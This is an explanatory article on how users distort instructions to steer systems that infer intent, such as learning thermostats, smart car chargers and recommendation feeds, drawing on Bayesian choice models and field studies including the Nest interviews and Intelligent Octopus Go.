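# How users distort their instructions to steer assistants that infer intent

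## How assistants infer what a user wants, and how users can mislead them

An intent-inferring assistant treats what a person enters or does as evidence of a goal, and acts on its estimate of that goal. Learning thermostats, music and video feeds, and some electric-car chargers work this way, as does much of the training of chatbots. Many users notice this, and some begin to give strategic inputs, which they choose for their effect on the system's estimate or later behaviour and not only to express what they want now.

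evcc, a program that manages electric car charging at home, takes the driver's instructions literally. A driver who plugs in the car in the evening enters a charge level and a departure time, such as 7 am, and the program schedules charging to reach that level by then. If the household has a tariff that varies through the day, it charges in the cheapest hours before departure. If it has neither price nor emissions data, it charges shortly before departure so that the battery is still warm when the driver sets off.

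A charger could also estimate the need behind the request. In *Predictability of electric vehicle charging*, Kreft, Brudermueller and colleagues (2024) predicted how long a car would stay plugged in and how much energy it would take, based on when it was plugged in and its past sessions. They note that drivers who care most about comfort will ask for the car to be ready as soon as possible, while the grid benefits most when drivers enter their real departure time and energy need. So "7 am" might mean "I leave at seven" or "I leave at nine and would like a margin". Kreft and colleagues propose showing drivers the predictions as recommended settings. If a charger acted on the predictions directly, and the car had left at nine on forty past mornings, it might override the 7 am entry and finish at half past eight. That would often be sensible, but it would give a driver who really must leave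 at seven a reason to enter six.

### Explicit and implicit signals

A preference signal is any input or behaviour from which a system learns what a person wants. Explicit signals are statements, such as a temperature setting, a star rating, a deadline, or a tap on "Not interested". Implicit signals come from ordinary use, such as the time someone spends on a video (dwell time), a skip, a search, or motion in a hallway. Explicit signals take effort and few users give them, so designers rely heavily on implicit ones.

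An assistant can infer what a user wants from almost any behaviour. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) surveys robots that learn from a person pushing them away or switching them off, and even from the state of a room. For example, shoes in a neat row by the door are evidence that somebody cares about keeping them neat. The paper describes such information as "leaked" because the person never meant to tell the robot anything.

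People who know that a system infers what they want from their behaviour can change that behaviour to steer it. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), Li, Kuo and colleagues interviewed 34 users of recommendation platforms, mostly Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and Xiaohongshu, and found that the usual categories of explicit and implicit feedback did not cover what they heard. They added "intentional implicit feedback", which is ordinary-looking behaviour that users perform because they expect the platform to draw a conclusion from it. Twenty people mentioned ignoring or swiping past posts for this reason, 19 mentioned searching, 14 clicking and four lingering on a post, while 21 mentioned using the "Not interested" button. Most of the sample was aged 18 to 25, and the counts only record who brought up a behaviour in conversation, so they show that the practice exists but not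 how common it is. The practice makes logs harder to interpret, because skipping a post out of boredom looks the same as skipping it to influence the platform.

### From an input to an estimate

The usual way to turn a signal into an estimate is Bayes' rule:

P(r | c) = P(c | r) × P(r) ÷ Z

Here r is a candidate goal, which the literature calls a reward function because it scores outcomes by how much the person would want them, and c is the option the person chose. The prior, P(r), is the probability of the goal before the assistant sees the choice. The likelihood, P(c | r), is the probability that someone with goal r would choose c. The posterior, P(r | c), is the probability of the goal after the assistant sees the choice. Dividing by Z, the sum of P(c | r) × P(r) over all the candidate goals, makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

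The likelihood has to come from somewhere, and the standard source is the Boltzmann model of choice, under which people choose better options more often:

P(c | r) = exp(β × r(c)) ÷ Σ exp(β × r(c′))

The sum runs over every option c′ available to the person, including c, and exp is the exponential function. The term r(c) is the score, under goal r, of the result of choosing c. A time on a screen has no value in itself, so Jeon and colleagues use a "grounding function" that links each option to the behaviour it produces in the machine. For example, "7 am" gets the score of the charging schedule it sets off. The symbol β is the rationality parameter. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a person with β = 0 chooses at random, and as β grows towards infinity the person always picks the best option.

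Suppose the charger's designers allow for two goals, leaving at seven and leaving at nine, and the driver can enter either time. Past sessions suggest a 30% chance of a seven o'clock departure. The scores below are invented, with β set to 1. A car that is charged late is a serious nuisance to someone leaving at seven, while someone leaving at nine gains a little from cheaper power.

| | Leaves at 7 | Leaves at 9 |
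|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Score of entering "7 am" | 2 | 0 |
| Score of entering "9 am" | 0 | 1 |
| Likelihood of "7 am" | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.264 | 0.188 |
| Posterior after "7 am" | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The 0.88 is exp(2) ÷ (exp(2) + exp(0)), and the 0.27 is exp(0) ÷ (exp(0) + exp(1)). One entry raises the probability of a seven o'clock departure from 30% to 58%. If the driver enters the same time on the next two evenings, and the departure habit stays the same, the estimate rises to 82% and then 94%. The estimate depends heavily on β. With β = 3, the first entry alone would raise it to 90%, and with β = 0, no number of entries would change it.

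Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a chatbot on people's comparisons between answers, uses the same approach. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the Boltzmann model is still standard in RLHF, and β is usually a single fixed number that represents how noisy the feedback is overall.

### What the likelihood takes for granted

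More data will usually correct a poor prior but not a poor likelihood, because the likelihood determines how the data are interpreted. It is in effect an assumption about why people act. In the charging example, r(c) scores the schedule an entry produces tonight, and the formula has no term for the entry's effect on tomorrow's estimate. A driver who considers that effect is therefore maximising something the formula leaves out.

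Suppose the driver leaves at nine but enters "7 am" nine nights in ten, suspecting that the charger trims margins. The true likelihood of that entry from a nine o'clock driver is then 0.9, but the model uses 0.27. With the correct figure, three such entries would lower the estimated probability of a seven o'clock departure only slightly, from 30% to 29%. The standard formula instead raises it to 94%, which is near-certainty in the wrong goal.

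A naive learner is a system built on the assumption that input reflects a person's preferences and not their beliefs about the system. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) describes this as the traditional assumption of data-driven platforms. If someone skips a video, the platform's engineers assume the person would have skipped it under any algorithm. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) instead calls users "naive" if they respond to each item for its immediate payoff, and observes that platforms typically treat such behaviour as the ground truth about a person's tastes. Inverse reinforcement learning, a method used in robotics, makes a similar assumption when it infers a goal from watching someone act. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes the person being watched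 as "oblivious or indifferent to the learner", and adds that people whose interests conflict may have reason to misrepresent their preferences.

The nearest evidence on how much damage a wrong likelihood does comes from simulations of people with ordinary biases. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared inference that used the correct model of a simulated person's bias with inference that always assumed the Boltzmann model, both in randomly generated decision problems and in a driving task. The wrong assumption lowered accuracy by far more than accuracy varied from one bias to another. None of the simulated people was trying to steer the learner, so the result applies to steering only by analogy. The analogy is close, because short-sighted and scheming people both behave in ways that the assumed likelihood does not describe. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) states that if a model cannot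 explain what people do when their reward is known, it cannot be used to recover the correct reward from behaviour alone.

Collecting a different signal may only postpone the problem. Cen and colleagues imagine a platform that notices users rationing their "likes" and begins to track dwell time, until users find out and change how they scroll. In their mathematical model, strategic behaviour can also raise the platform's payoff by supplying cues the platform would otherwise miss, provided the algorithm stays fixed and the interests of user and platform are close enough. It does harm when the platform reuses the data to train or judge a different algorithm, because the same users would have responded differently to that algorithm.

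### Four forms of distortion

- Misreport: stating a goal, time, amount or preference that one knows to be false. A driver who leaves at nine enters seven.
- Exaggeration: giving an input in the true direction but stronger than the real preference. A viewer who found a film passable gives it five stars to get more of the genre.
- Withholding: holding back a true signal so that the system will not learn from it. A listener ignores a "guilty pleasure" song for fear of a flood of similar ones, to take an example from Cen and colleagues.
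- Staged behaviour: performing an action so that a sensor or log records it. Someone at home walks past a thermostat's motion sensor to keep the heating on.

Real cases can fit more than one of these categories. Li and colleagues open with a student who skips quickly past videos she usually enjoys, hoping for some variety. She is both withholding watch time and staging a skip. Users also try to influence what other people see. In the survey of 100 people in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), 32 had deliberately engaged with or avoided content for this reason, and one said they did it to support creators.

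In all four forms, the input misleads a naive learner about the person's preference, even if the person ends up better off. The listener with the guilty pleasure may well get a better playlist by hiding it, but the record of that listener's taste is still wrong, and it will stay wrong even if the service later changes how heavily it weights a single play.

### Error, changed tastes and teaching

Much misleading input is not meant to steer the assistant. Lee, Li and Low (2019), in *ACN-Data*, compared what drivers told a charging app with what they then did at two workplace sites in California, using test sessions from December 2018. At the Caltech site, drivers' stated lengths of stay had an average percentage error of 26%, compared with 16% for a statistical model of each driver's past sessions and 20% for a plain average of those sessions. Lee and colleagues attribute the gap partly to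 drivers having no incentive to be accurate. Their measure ignores the direction of an error, so it cannot separate people who ask for too much from people who guess badly.

Users' tastes also change. One person Li and colleagues interviewed had searched repeatedly for the volleyball anime *Haikyuu!!* and then took up another series. The platform kept filling her feed with *Haikyuu!!* even after she had searched for the new series. Her early clicks were sincere, but in a log, heavy clicking followed by ignoring the same content could be mistaken for deliberately withholding clicks.

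Temptation and ignorance also make it harder to infer what people want from what they do. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a daily smoker who wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour well and still miss what they value. In another example, a walker takes the long way round to a vegetarian café, perhaps to avoid a doughnut shop they would find too tempting, or perhaps because they were heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it had closed. The same route fits both explanations, but each implies a different preference.

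Clearer communication is the hardest case to distinguish from distortion, because it is also strategic input. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, describe a person showing a robot where it may walk. The robot already has the information that pavement is fine and must infer whether grass is too. If grass is fine, someone just walking to the goal takes either surface, whereas someone who wants to teach the robot always takes the grass. Like a distorting user, the teacher picks the route for its effect on the robot's estimate, but this choice makes the estimate more accurate. Swiping hard past a video one does dislike is also clearer communication. Distinguishing it from distortion requires some independent knowledge of what the person wants, to determine whether the input moves the estimate toward or away from it.

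A log rarely shows whether a user distorted a request. A driver who entered a departure time of seven and left at nine may have overslept, misjudged the morning, started a job with later hours or deliberately entered an earlier time than needed. Under the definition in Cen and colleagues' 2024 paper, a strategic user must hold a belief about how the algorithm works and adapt their behaviour to that belief, and the log shows neither. Researchers can ask users about both, but must then rely on users' accounts of their own habits. A more demanding method is to change what users believe about the system, keep everything else the same, and see whether their behaviour changes.

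## Learning thermostats in people's homes

Turning the dial on a learning thermostat changes the room's temperature and also affects the schedule the thermostat learns for later days. Someone who only wants a warmer evening may not want to change that schedule. Researchers have followed people living with these thermostats at home, in a few cases for well over a year, and some of those people began to manage what the thermostat learned.

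The Nest went on sale in the United States in October 2011 at $249, when an ordinary programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. It was the first mass-market thermostat there to use machine learning. *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013) reports interviews conducted between February and September 2012 with 23 people from 19 households that had installed a Nest. Ten of the households also kept diaries for three weeks, recording when they came and went, any changes they made to the thermostat and their reactions to it.

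Yang and Newman recruited through email and social media, including by contacting people who had posted about their Nest. They sought the person in charge of the thermostat in each household, who was a man in 18 of the 19. Most participants were technically skilled and fairly well off. Such people are probably quicker than most to form a theory of how a learning system works and act on it, so the study is useful for finding examples of strategic input but a poor basis for estimating how common it is.

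The Nest's Auto-Schedule feature built a weekly schedule from the temperature changes people made, producing a first version in about a week and revising it after that. Another feature, Auto-Away, switched the Nest to an energy-saving temperature chosen by the owner if a motion sensor in the wall unit detected no movement for about two hours. The manufacturer did not publish the details of its algorithm, so owners had to guess at them.

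Yang and Newman trace the trouble that followed to two challenges that the anthropologist Lucy Suchman had identified for interactive machines: the machine has limited access to what the user is doing and why, and the user has difficulty recognising the machine's limits. One participant, P16, faced the first when his pregnant daughter came to stay. He turned the temperature down for her, and complained that the Nest then learned the cooler setting as something he would want every day. P7, who lived with two other people, faced the second. He wondered whether changing the temperature every hour would confuse the Nest, and how several people's adjustments would affect it. The second challenge also limits strategic input, since people can only steer a learning system according to their own theory of how it works, which may be wrong.

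### How owners managed what the Nest learned

P17 adjusted his Nest constantly in the first week because it was fun. The schedule the Nest built was "all over the map", so he erased it, started again, and from then on changed the temperature no more than three times a day. This is withholding, since he held back some adjustments so that the Nest would not learn them. It may well have improved the Nest's estimate of what he wanted, because he had made many of the first week's adjustments for fun.

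P10, a professor with a partner and two children, set the Nest's schedule by hand because he did not want it to learn from his family. He thought they chose temperatures that were unnecessarily high or low and forgot to change them before going out. He was also withholding signals from the thermostat, but the signals were other people's. His family presumably wanted the temperatures they chose, at least when they chose them, but the resulting schedule reflected only P10's preferences.

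P4, a software developer who lived alone in Arizona, gave the clearest example of staged behaviour. While working at home one afternoon, he noticed the house getting warmer and found that Auto-Away had come on and the temperature had reached about 80°F (27°C). He set it back to 73°F and switched Auto-Away off. He then walked past the Nest once an hour for the next six hours, because he was not sure switching the feature off would be enough. A week later he found that the air conditioning had run all day in an empty house. He regretted his decision but left Auto-Away off. Although he staged the walks for the sensor, they correctly signalled that he was at home, so they were closer to the teacher walking on the grass to show a robot that grass is allowed than to a deception.

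P14 is a more doubtful case. In the first weeks, Auto-Away sometimes came on while he and his wife were at home, and each time they pressed the Nest to show they were there. Later it seldom came on, and he suspected that "we may have done that too much". Months afterwards he blamed the device's position on the wall instead. The presses were accurate and meant to control the temperature that day, so they were not strategic input. But P14's suspicion that honest corrections had lost him a feature he liked gave him a reason to stop making them, though Yang and Newman do not report that he did.

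Other owners let the Nest learn and then edited the result. P8 cleared out "all those little changes", and P2 rewrote the learned schedule six days after installing the device. These edits were not distortions, because the owners could see the system's estimate and correct it directly instead of working out which input would produce the right one. Most participants liked the Nest overall, mainly for its interface and remote control, but they were split over the learning. Nine told Yang and Newman that it remembered their settings well enough, and eight said that it did not work well.

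Yang and Newman do not describe anyone who set a false temperature to shift the schedule. They found that a handful of people withheld or staged input, and much of this probably made the thermostat's estimate of their preferences more accurate. The lack of false settings is unsurprising, because a false setting makes the house uncomfortable straight away, whereas a driver who gives a car charger a falsely early departure time suffers little inconvenience. The Nest's goals also roughly matched its owner's, and people have less to gain by misleading an assistant whose goals are like their own.

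### A year or more later

Owners did not keep up the attention that all this takes. *Making Sustainability Sustainable* (Yang, Newman and Forlizzi, 2014) revisits the first set of interviews and adds new ones. In the early months, many owners had taken on the chore of checking what the Nest had learned. P18 found that a 75°F setting he had made on a Wednesday afternoon had spread to the four other weekdays. P8 checked the schedule "every now and then" for anything crazy.

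The follow-up interviews took place in August and September 2013, with 15 people from nine of the original households, who had by then owned a Nest for 12 to 21 months. Many could not remember when they had last looked at their schedule, and only two said explicitly that they still paid attention to the Nest to save energy. When the interviewers asked people to open their current schedules and energy records, someone in each of four households discovered that the Nest was not doing what they had thought. P4 had left his Nest in Away mode for a weekend, and the air conditioning had kept the house at 80°F, although he usually set it to 85°F when the house was empty during the day. He had not changed the Away temperature since installing the device. P23 believed that the Nest had learned what temperature she and her husband liked at various times of day. Her husband then found that one of their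 two Nests had no schedule at all, though its learning function was on.

So people seem to deliberately manage a thermostat's learning mostly in the first few months. That limits how much distortion can build up, but an odd input from the first weeks may stay in the schedule for a long time, because after those months the schedule changes little and hardly anyone reads it.

The same interviews show that owners' adjustments, though sincere, could together give a poor picture of what they had wanted when they bought the device. Every participant gave saving energy as one reason for buying a Nest, but they often touched the dial because they were uncomfortable. Yang and colleagues point out that a thermostat that learns only from such adjustments can end up putting comfort ahead of savings.

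### Three designs in thirty British homes

A British trial came closer to comparing a thermostat that learns with one that does not. In *It is too Hot*, Alan, Shann and colleagues (2016) installed their own thermostats in 30 households for four weeks in February and March 2015. The price of heating changed every half hour and ranged from 5 to 35 pence, following the wholesale electricity market of January 2014. Each household started with an online budget of £100. The researchers deducted a charge for the hours the boiler ran, and the household kept the rest.

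They allocated the households in turn to three designs, ten to each:

- In the manual design, users set four sliders that fixed the temperature for each band of prices. Nothing learned.
- In the direct-learning design, each press of the plus or minus button updated a model of the temperature the household wanted at each price. The thermostat then heated to the model's best estimate for the current price.
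- In the indirect-learning design, a new setting also updated the model, but the thermostat heated to the temperature the user had entered. After an hour it went back to the model's estimate.

The direct-learning design used Bayesian inference, so it treated any single input as noisy evidence. If the model already had a firm estimate, one press might not move the setpoint (the temperature the thermostat heats to) by even half a degree. Most users knew that they then had to press again. P3, an antiques dealer, noticed that the predicted monthly cost changed before the temperature did, and that she seemed to need "four presses per half degree". She concluded that the button worked in tenths of a degree, and did not realize that her repeated presses were overcoming the model's existing estimate. Alan and colleagues report that users of this design did not attribute the extra presses to learning.

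### Why an average invites exaggeration

A simple average shows why a cautious learner can tempt people to overstate what they want. This is an illustration and not the code of either product. Suppose a thermostat has learned 19°C, and this estimate carries the weight of four past inputs. It adds each new input to the average and heats to the result. A user who wants 21°C now and enters 21 gets

(4 × 19 + 21) ÷ 5 = 19.4°C.

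To get 21°C the user has to find the input x that solves (4 × 19 + x) ÷ 5 = 21, which is 29°C. More generally, if the learned temperature is m, its weight is n past inputs and the user wants t, the required input is

x = m + (n + 1) × (t − m).

The exaggeration therefore grows with the amount the system has learned. If the user wants 19°C again the next evening, the thermostat is now at 21°C with a weight of five, so they have to enter 9°C. If they want 21°C again on the third evening, they have to enter 33°C. Over the three evenings, the user has entered 29, 9 and 33°C while only wanting temperatures between 19 and 21°C.

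A slower alternative is to enter 21°C repeatedly. It takes 12 entries to raise the average to 20.5°C, and no number of them will raise it all the way to 21°C. Both methods counteract the averaging, but with repetition each recorded entry is accurate, and the only distortion is that one wish is counted many times.

In this example, the exaggerating user still gets the temperature they want tonight, because the average is 21°C. The exaggeration does harm if somebody uses the log for another purpose, such as fitting a new model that accounts for the weather, because the inputs made sense only under the old averaging rule. Cen and colleagues raise this problem about platforms that reuse behavioural data to train a different algorithm.

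The indirect-learning design removes most of the temptation to exaggerate. A user who enters 21 gets 21 for an hour, regardless of what the model learns from it, and so has no reason to enter 29. Users still have a reason to repeat a setting, though. P23, who had this design, sometimes set the temperature again before the hour was up. Each saved setting updated the model, so one long cold evening could count as several pieces of evidence.

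### The boost button and the null results

All three designs also had a boost button, which turned the heating on continuously for one hour. It was an override in the strict sense, because the system carried out the command as given and learned nothing from it. The one-hour setting in the indirect design looks similar to the user but is not an override, because the model learns from it. Alan and colleagues included the button so that users could define exceptions, and some households used it that way. One user left the settings alone and pressed the button on cold mornings.

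On average, households with a learning design showed no sign of favouring the button that keeps input out of the model, though they might be expected to if people worry about what a thermostat learns. The table shows means per household over the month, rounded to whole numbers, with standard deviations in brackets.

| | Manual | Direct learning | Indirect learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature changes on the home page | 37 (53) | 13 (14) | 19 (23) |
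| Edits to the heating schedule | 18 (15) | 48 (51) | 22 (19) |
| Boost presses | 18 (14) | 7 (4) | 14 (11) |
| Spent from the £100 | £55 (£22) | £55 (£33) | £30 (£15) |

Households with the manual thermostat pressed boost most often, although it did not learn and so gave them no reason to hide their input. Even that difference may be due to chance, since Alan and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the designs in how people used the controls, the temperatures they set, the temperatures in their homes or what they saved. The trial is weak evidence for or against strategic input. With ten households per design, and a spread between households that sometimes exceeded the average, it could easily have missed a sizeable effect. Alan and colleagues were also not looking for strategic input, and the three interfaces differed in more than whether they learned.

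A simpler explanation for the lack of steering is that people were content. In interviews with 26 of the 30 households, everyone was happy for the thermostat to respond to prices on their behalf, and they mostly felt in control. Only two complained about the temperatures it chose. P3 came home to find the house far too warm, and P9 wanted it cooler at night and wished the thermostat would "let me decide more". However, the trial lasted only a month, and satisfaction can fade. P16 in the Nest study was pleased with his thermostat when Yang and Newman first spoke to him in February, but by August he was thinking of taking it out.

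Several of the British users, including a doctoral student in computer science, also thought the thermostat was learning their habits by the hour and the day of the week. In fact, it connected temperatures with prices and ignored the time of day. This mistake was more common with the indirect design. A user who avoided touching the dial on Monday evening, so as not to create a Monday habit, would instead have withheld evidence about how much warmth the household wanted at that evening's price.

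### Turning the dial too far for other reasons

People also overshoot on thermostats that don't learn. *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986) describes two folk theories of the thermostat, drawn from interviews with Michigan residents. In the feedback theory, the thermostat turns the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. In the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat comes out, like the knob on a gas burner, so a higher setting warms the house faster. Heating engineers regard the feedback theory as simplified but essentially correct. The furnaces run at a constant rate, so setting the thermostat to 25°C doesn't bring a room to 20°C any sooner than setting it to 20°C.

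Kempton's best example is a well-educated man he calls Bill, who compared the dial to a gas pedal. Bill said that on a cold day he might turn it up high and then down after a while. At other times he felt this was sinful, so he set the dial to the temperature he would eventually want and put up with the cold.

Kempton estimated that between 25% and 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. His evidence was thin, as he acknowledged. Two of the 12 people in his detailed interviews held the full theory, and at least three more held part of it. In a Welsh study of 38 new houses, 62% of residents said turning the thermostat all the way up would warm a cold house faster. Among 43 students in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 24% and 46% would have turned the thermostat past the temperature they wanted, depending on what the researchers had asked them beforehand.

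A valve user who wants 20°C and enters 25°C believes a higher setting makes the furnace heat the room faster. The input is in effect exaggerated, and a naive learner will take it at face value, but the user isn't trying to steer the learner. The valve user would overshoot with an ordinary thermostat too, whereas someone who enters 29 on an averaging thermostat to get 21 would just enter 21 on an ordinary one. Logs might also help distinguish the two, because the valve user has to turn the dial back down to keep the room from reaching 25°C, while the other user can leave the setting at 29 because the thermostat only heats to 21. Explaining how a furnace works should discourage the valve user's habit, but explaining how an average works could well encourage the other user to exaggerate.

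Even the valve user who overshoots may partly want the extra heat. Kempton points out that when the air in a cold house reaches the right temperature, the walls, furniture and a person's clothes are still cold, so someone who has just come in does not yet feel warm. Turning the dial up for a while and then down again is more comfortable. In that case the high setting accurately reflects what the person wants for the next half hour, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a lasting preference for 25°C.

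Passing wishes of this sort seem to be the usual reason for touching the controls. In *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments*, Pathak, Kang and colleagues (2024) sent short questions to the phones of people in 20 homes in Massachusetts and Colorado in the autumn of 2023, some at random times and some just after a thermostat change. The questions covered clothes, fans and windows as well as heating. Of 220 answers that gave a motive, 118 were reactions to feeling too hot or too cold at that moment and 19 had to do with another person. Fewer than 20 concerned a routine, which is what a schedule-learning thermostat is designed to detect. None of the twelve categories the researchers used for the answers was about influencing what the thermostat would do later. The study was not about learning thermostats, so the lack of such a category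 is little evidence that people don't try to influence them, but the answers do show that an odd setting can have many other explanations.

Some households make hardly any adjustments for a thermostat to learn from. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* tested Kempton's ideas against a year of radiator settings from 47 flats in the south of England, and found that about a quarter of the households rarely or never touched the controls.

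### Flagging exceptions

Yang and Newman proposed a remedy they call exception flagging. The thermostat keeps learning from ordinary use, and the user marks the occasional input it should ignore. P16 could then have cooled the house for his daughter and marked the change as temporary, and P17 would not have needed to ration himself. Exception flagging requires less effort from users than alternatives such as a special training period or regular reviews of what the system has learned, which Yang and Newman doubted anyone would put up with for a thermostat.

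Yang and Newman thought a way to flag exceptions would be easy to build but hard to get people to use. People often cannot tell at the time whether an action is an exception. Someone who turns up the heating on the first cold night of October may be dealing with one odd night or starting a winter habit. It is easier to judge afterwards, but Yang and Newman did not know how or when a system should ask. The follow-up study raises another doubt, since people who have stopped looking at their schedule are unlikely to keep labelling their inputs. Some people may not even know that the thermostat learns. In many of the Nest households, those who had not bought the device used it just like their old thermostat, so the relatives whose input worried P10 were the people least likely to flag it.

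Users can also flag changes strategically. If P10 had been able to mark changes as exceptions, he could have marked every change his family made. The log would then contain genuine temperatures with false labels.

The boost button avoided the labelling problem by building the exception into the command, so users didn't have to do anything extra. But it could only make a house warmer for an hour, not cooler, so it would not have helped P16's daughter. It also kept out information that the learner needed. P21, who had the indirect-learning design, liked to press boost when the price fell to 5 pence. This was a preference about price, which the model was meant to learn. By using the boost button, P21 unintentionally withheld it from the model.

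### What current thermostats do

Google has ended support for the first-generation Nest that Yang and Newman studied. It stopped working with the company's apps on 25 October 2025, according to Google's *End of support for Nest Learning Thermostats (1st & 2nd gen)*. Android Central's *Google is dropping support for the first two generations* reports that Google will sell no new Learning Thermostats in Europe. Google still supports later models, which also learn from users' dial adjustments, though more cautiously.

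Google's *How Nest thermostats learn* covers the third generation and earlier, as well as the Thermostat E. For about the first week, the thermostat learns from every change someone makes to the temperature. After that, it learns only from a pattern of at least two similar changes. A change made on two weekdays in a row applies to every weekday, and one made on a Friday and the following Saturday applies to all seven days. A guest who stays two nights can therefore change the household's weekly schedule, while a one-night guest can do so only if the thermostat is new.

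This means owners don't need to ration one-off adjustments, and they can benefit from repeating a change. Google's *Change the temperature to update the thermostat schedule* advises owners who dislike a learned temperature to make the same change at the same time for a few days "until it learns", or to edit the schedule. Such repetition is honest teaching if the owner's habits have changed. Exaggerating, as in the averaging example, gains nothing because Auto-Schedule only uses temperatures that somebody has set. An owner who entered 29°C hoping to get 21°C would, if anything, teach it 29°C.

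Google also explains that Auto-Schedule doesn't change settings the owner entered by hand. If the 2012 software worked the same way, this may explain P17's experience. Nine months in, he reported that his Nest had stopped learning after he deleted its temporary changes. He said he had entered everything on the schedule himself and that the problem was probably his own fault.

Staging would still affect these models. According to Google, from the second day the thermostat uses how often people adjust the temperature or walk in front of it to estimate when they are at home, so P4's hourly walks would count as signs that someone was there.

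On the fourth-generation thermostat, the successor to the earlier learning feature is Smart Schedule, which comes closer to what Yang and Newman had in mind. According to Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*, the thermostat displays a message when it is learning from a change. Owners can choose whether it revises the schedule automatically, sends suggestions they can accept or reject, or leaves the schedule alone. They can also erase what it has learned. The message addresses part of Suchman's second challenge because people no longer have to guess whether an adjustment counts. The suggestions let owners decide afterwards whether a change was an exception, when that is easier to judge, but only if they still read notifications a year later.

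This model can also hold a temperature for up to 24 hours, and Google's *Hold the temperature on your thermostat* lists having visitors as one reason to do so. A hold may therefore be a way to mark a temperature as an exception, though the instructions do not specify whether the thermostat learns from it. If the temperature an owner wants is not on the list, the owner must first make an ordinary temperature change and then start the hold, and Smart Schedule learns from ordinary changes. On both new and old models, the surest way to keep an adjustment out of the schedule is to turn learning off altogether, as Google's *Disable learning for the temperature schedule* explains.

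Current products have fixed some of the problems that led people to ration and erase in 2012, but they still infer habits from actions whose reasons they cannot observe. It is harder to tell whether owners still try to manage them, because recent research mostly looks at overrides of the automation's choices and not at the reasons for them. *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?* (2026), an analysis of smart-thermostat data from Michigan, cites a 2021 finding that smart thermostats alone saved no energy, partly because users overrode their algorithms. In *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes*, Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues (2026) reviewed 541 studies of home heating and identified four tensions, including one between automation and residents' sense of control, but none about people deliberately steering what the system infers. They warn that when a system's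 inferred preferences do not match what residents feel, the results can be hard to correct.

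## Charge targets and departure times given to smart car chargers

A false entry in a car-charging app causes the user little discomfort, unlike a false thermostat setting. On Intelligent Octopus Go, a British electricity tariff for owners of electric cars, a false entry could also cut the household's bill.

Octopus Energy supplies the tariff, *Intelligent Octopus Go*. According to its sales page, 653,000 British households had a smart tariff for electric cars in July 2025. More than half of them were with Octopus, and most of those used Intelligent Octopus Go, so it had at least 160,000 users.

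### From a request to a schedule

The driver links either the car or the home charger to the Octopus app, then enters how much charge the car needs and when it must be ready. Octopus turns these entries into a schedule and a bill roughly as follows:

1. It converts the charge into hours. For example, 28 kWh takes four hours on a typical 7 kW home charger.
2. It looks at expected wholesale prices between the time the driver plugs in and the ready-by time, and picks the cheapest half hours.
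3. It tells the car or charger when to start and stop, and may revise the plan along the way.
4. It marks those half hours as smart charging and bills them at the off-peak rate.

A driver who cannot wait can press "bump charge", an override that starts charging at once but costs the day rate.

Under the terms in Octopus Energy's *Smart Tariffs* (2023), the company puts the driver's stated preferences first and optimises around them. It may also collect those preferences and records of what the driver does, and use them to improve how it runs the equipment. The driver's entries are therefore evidence of what the driver wants as well as instructions, although the terms do not describe the scheduler learning a driver's habits.

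The house gets the off-peak rate every night from 23:30 to 05:30, whether or not the car is charging. Octopus can also charge the car outside those hours, and until 2026 any half hour it chose became cheap for the whole home. According to Agile Buddy's *Octopus Intelligent Go*, the reduced rate covered all the electricity used in that period, including by washing machines and tumble dryers.

This gave drivers a reason to distort their requests. A house received more cheap electricity when Octopus had to fit more charging outside the night window. Someone who asked for a lot of energy by an early hour could get several cheap slots outside that window, while someone who asked for a little by a later hour might get none. The tariff was meant to move charging to times that suited the grid, but households got more of the discount when their requests left less room to do so.

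### What a false request could save

In July 2024, one driver gave an example in *Intelligent Octopus Go works like a dream*, a thread on a forum for owners of MG electric cars. A car with an 84 kWh battery needs 20% more charge, which is about 17 kWh or two and a half hours of charging. The driver plugs in at 16:30 and sets a ready-by time of 05:30. If the driver asks for 20%, Octopus will probably charge the car overnight. But if the driver asks for 100%, Octopus has to plan for about 13 hours of charging, allowing for losses, which is all the time available. Charging therefore starts at once, and the car is full by 19:00.

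Drivers disagreed about how long the cheap rate lasted once the car was full. The one who posted the example said that, with some chargers, the house kept that rate for all the planned slots. Another, who had one of those chargers, said the normal price returned at the end of the half hour in which charging stopped.

The table below shows the cost of both versions under the billing rules that applied before 2026, but at recent rates. The sales page lists smart charging from 6.5p per kWh in December 2026. Octopus quotes the day rate to each customer, so the table assumes 30p, near the top of the regional range in Octopus Energy's *Intelligent Octopus Go Rates from October 2025*. It also assumes the house uses 10 kWh between 16:30 and 23:30, including 4 kWh before 19:00.

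| | Car | House, 16:30 to 23:30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True request (add 20%) | £1.09 | £3.00 | £4.09 |
| Inflated request, house cheap until the car is full | £1.09 | £2.06 | £3.15 |
| Inflated request, house cheap until 23:30 | £1.09 | £0.65 | £1.74 |

The inflated request saves either 94p or £2.35 in an evening, all of it on electricity used in the house. Over 200 such evenings a year, that would be £188 or £470. A household that used little electricity in the evening would save much less, and one that charged a home battery during the extra slots could save more.

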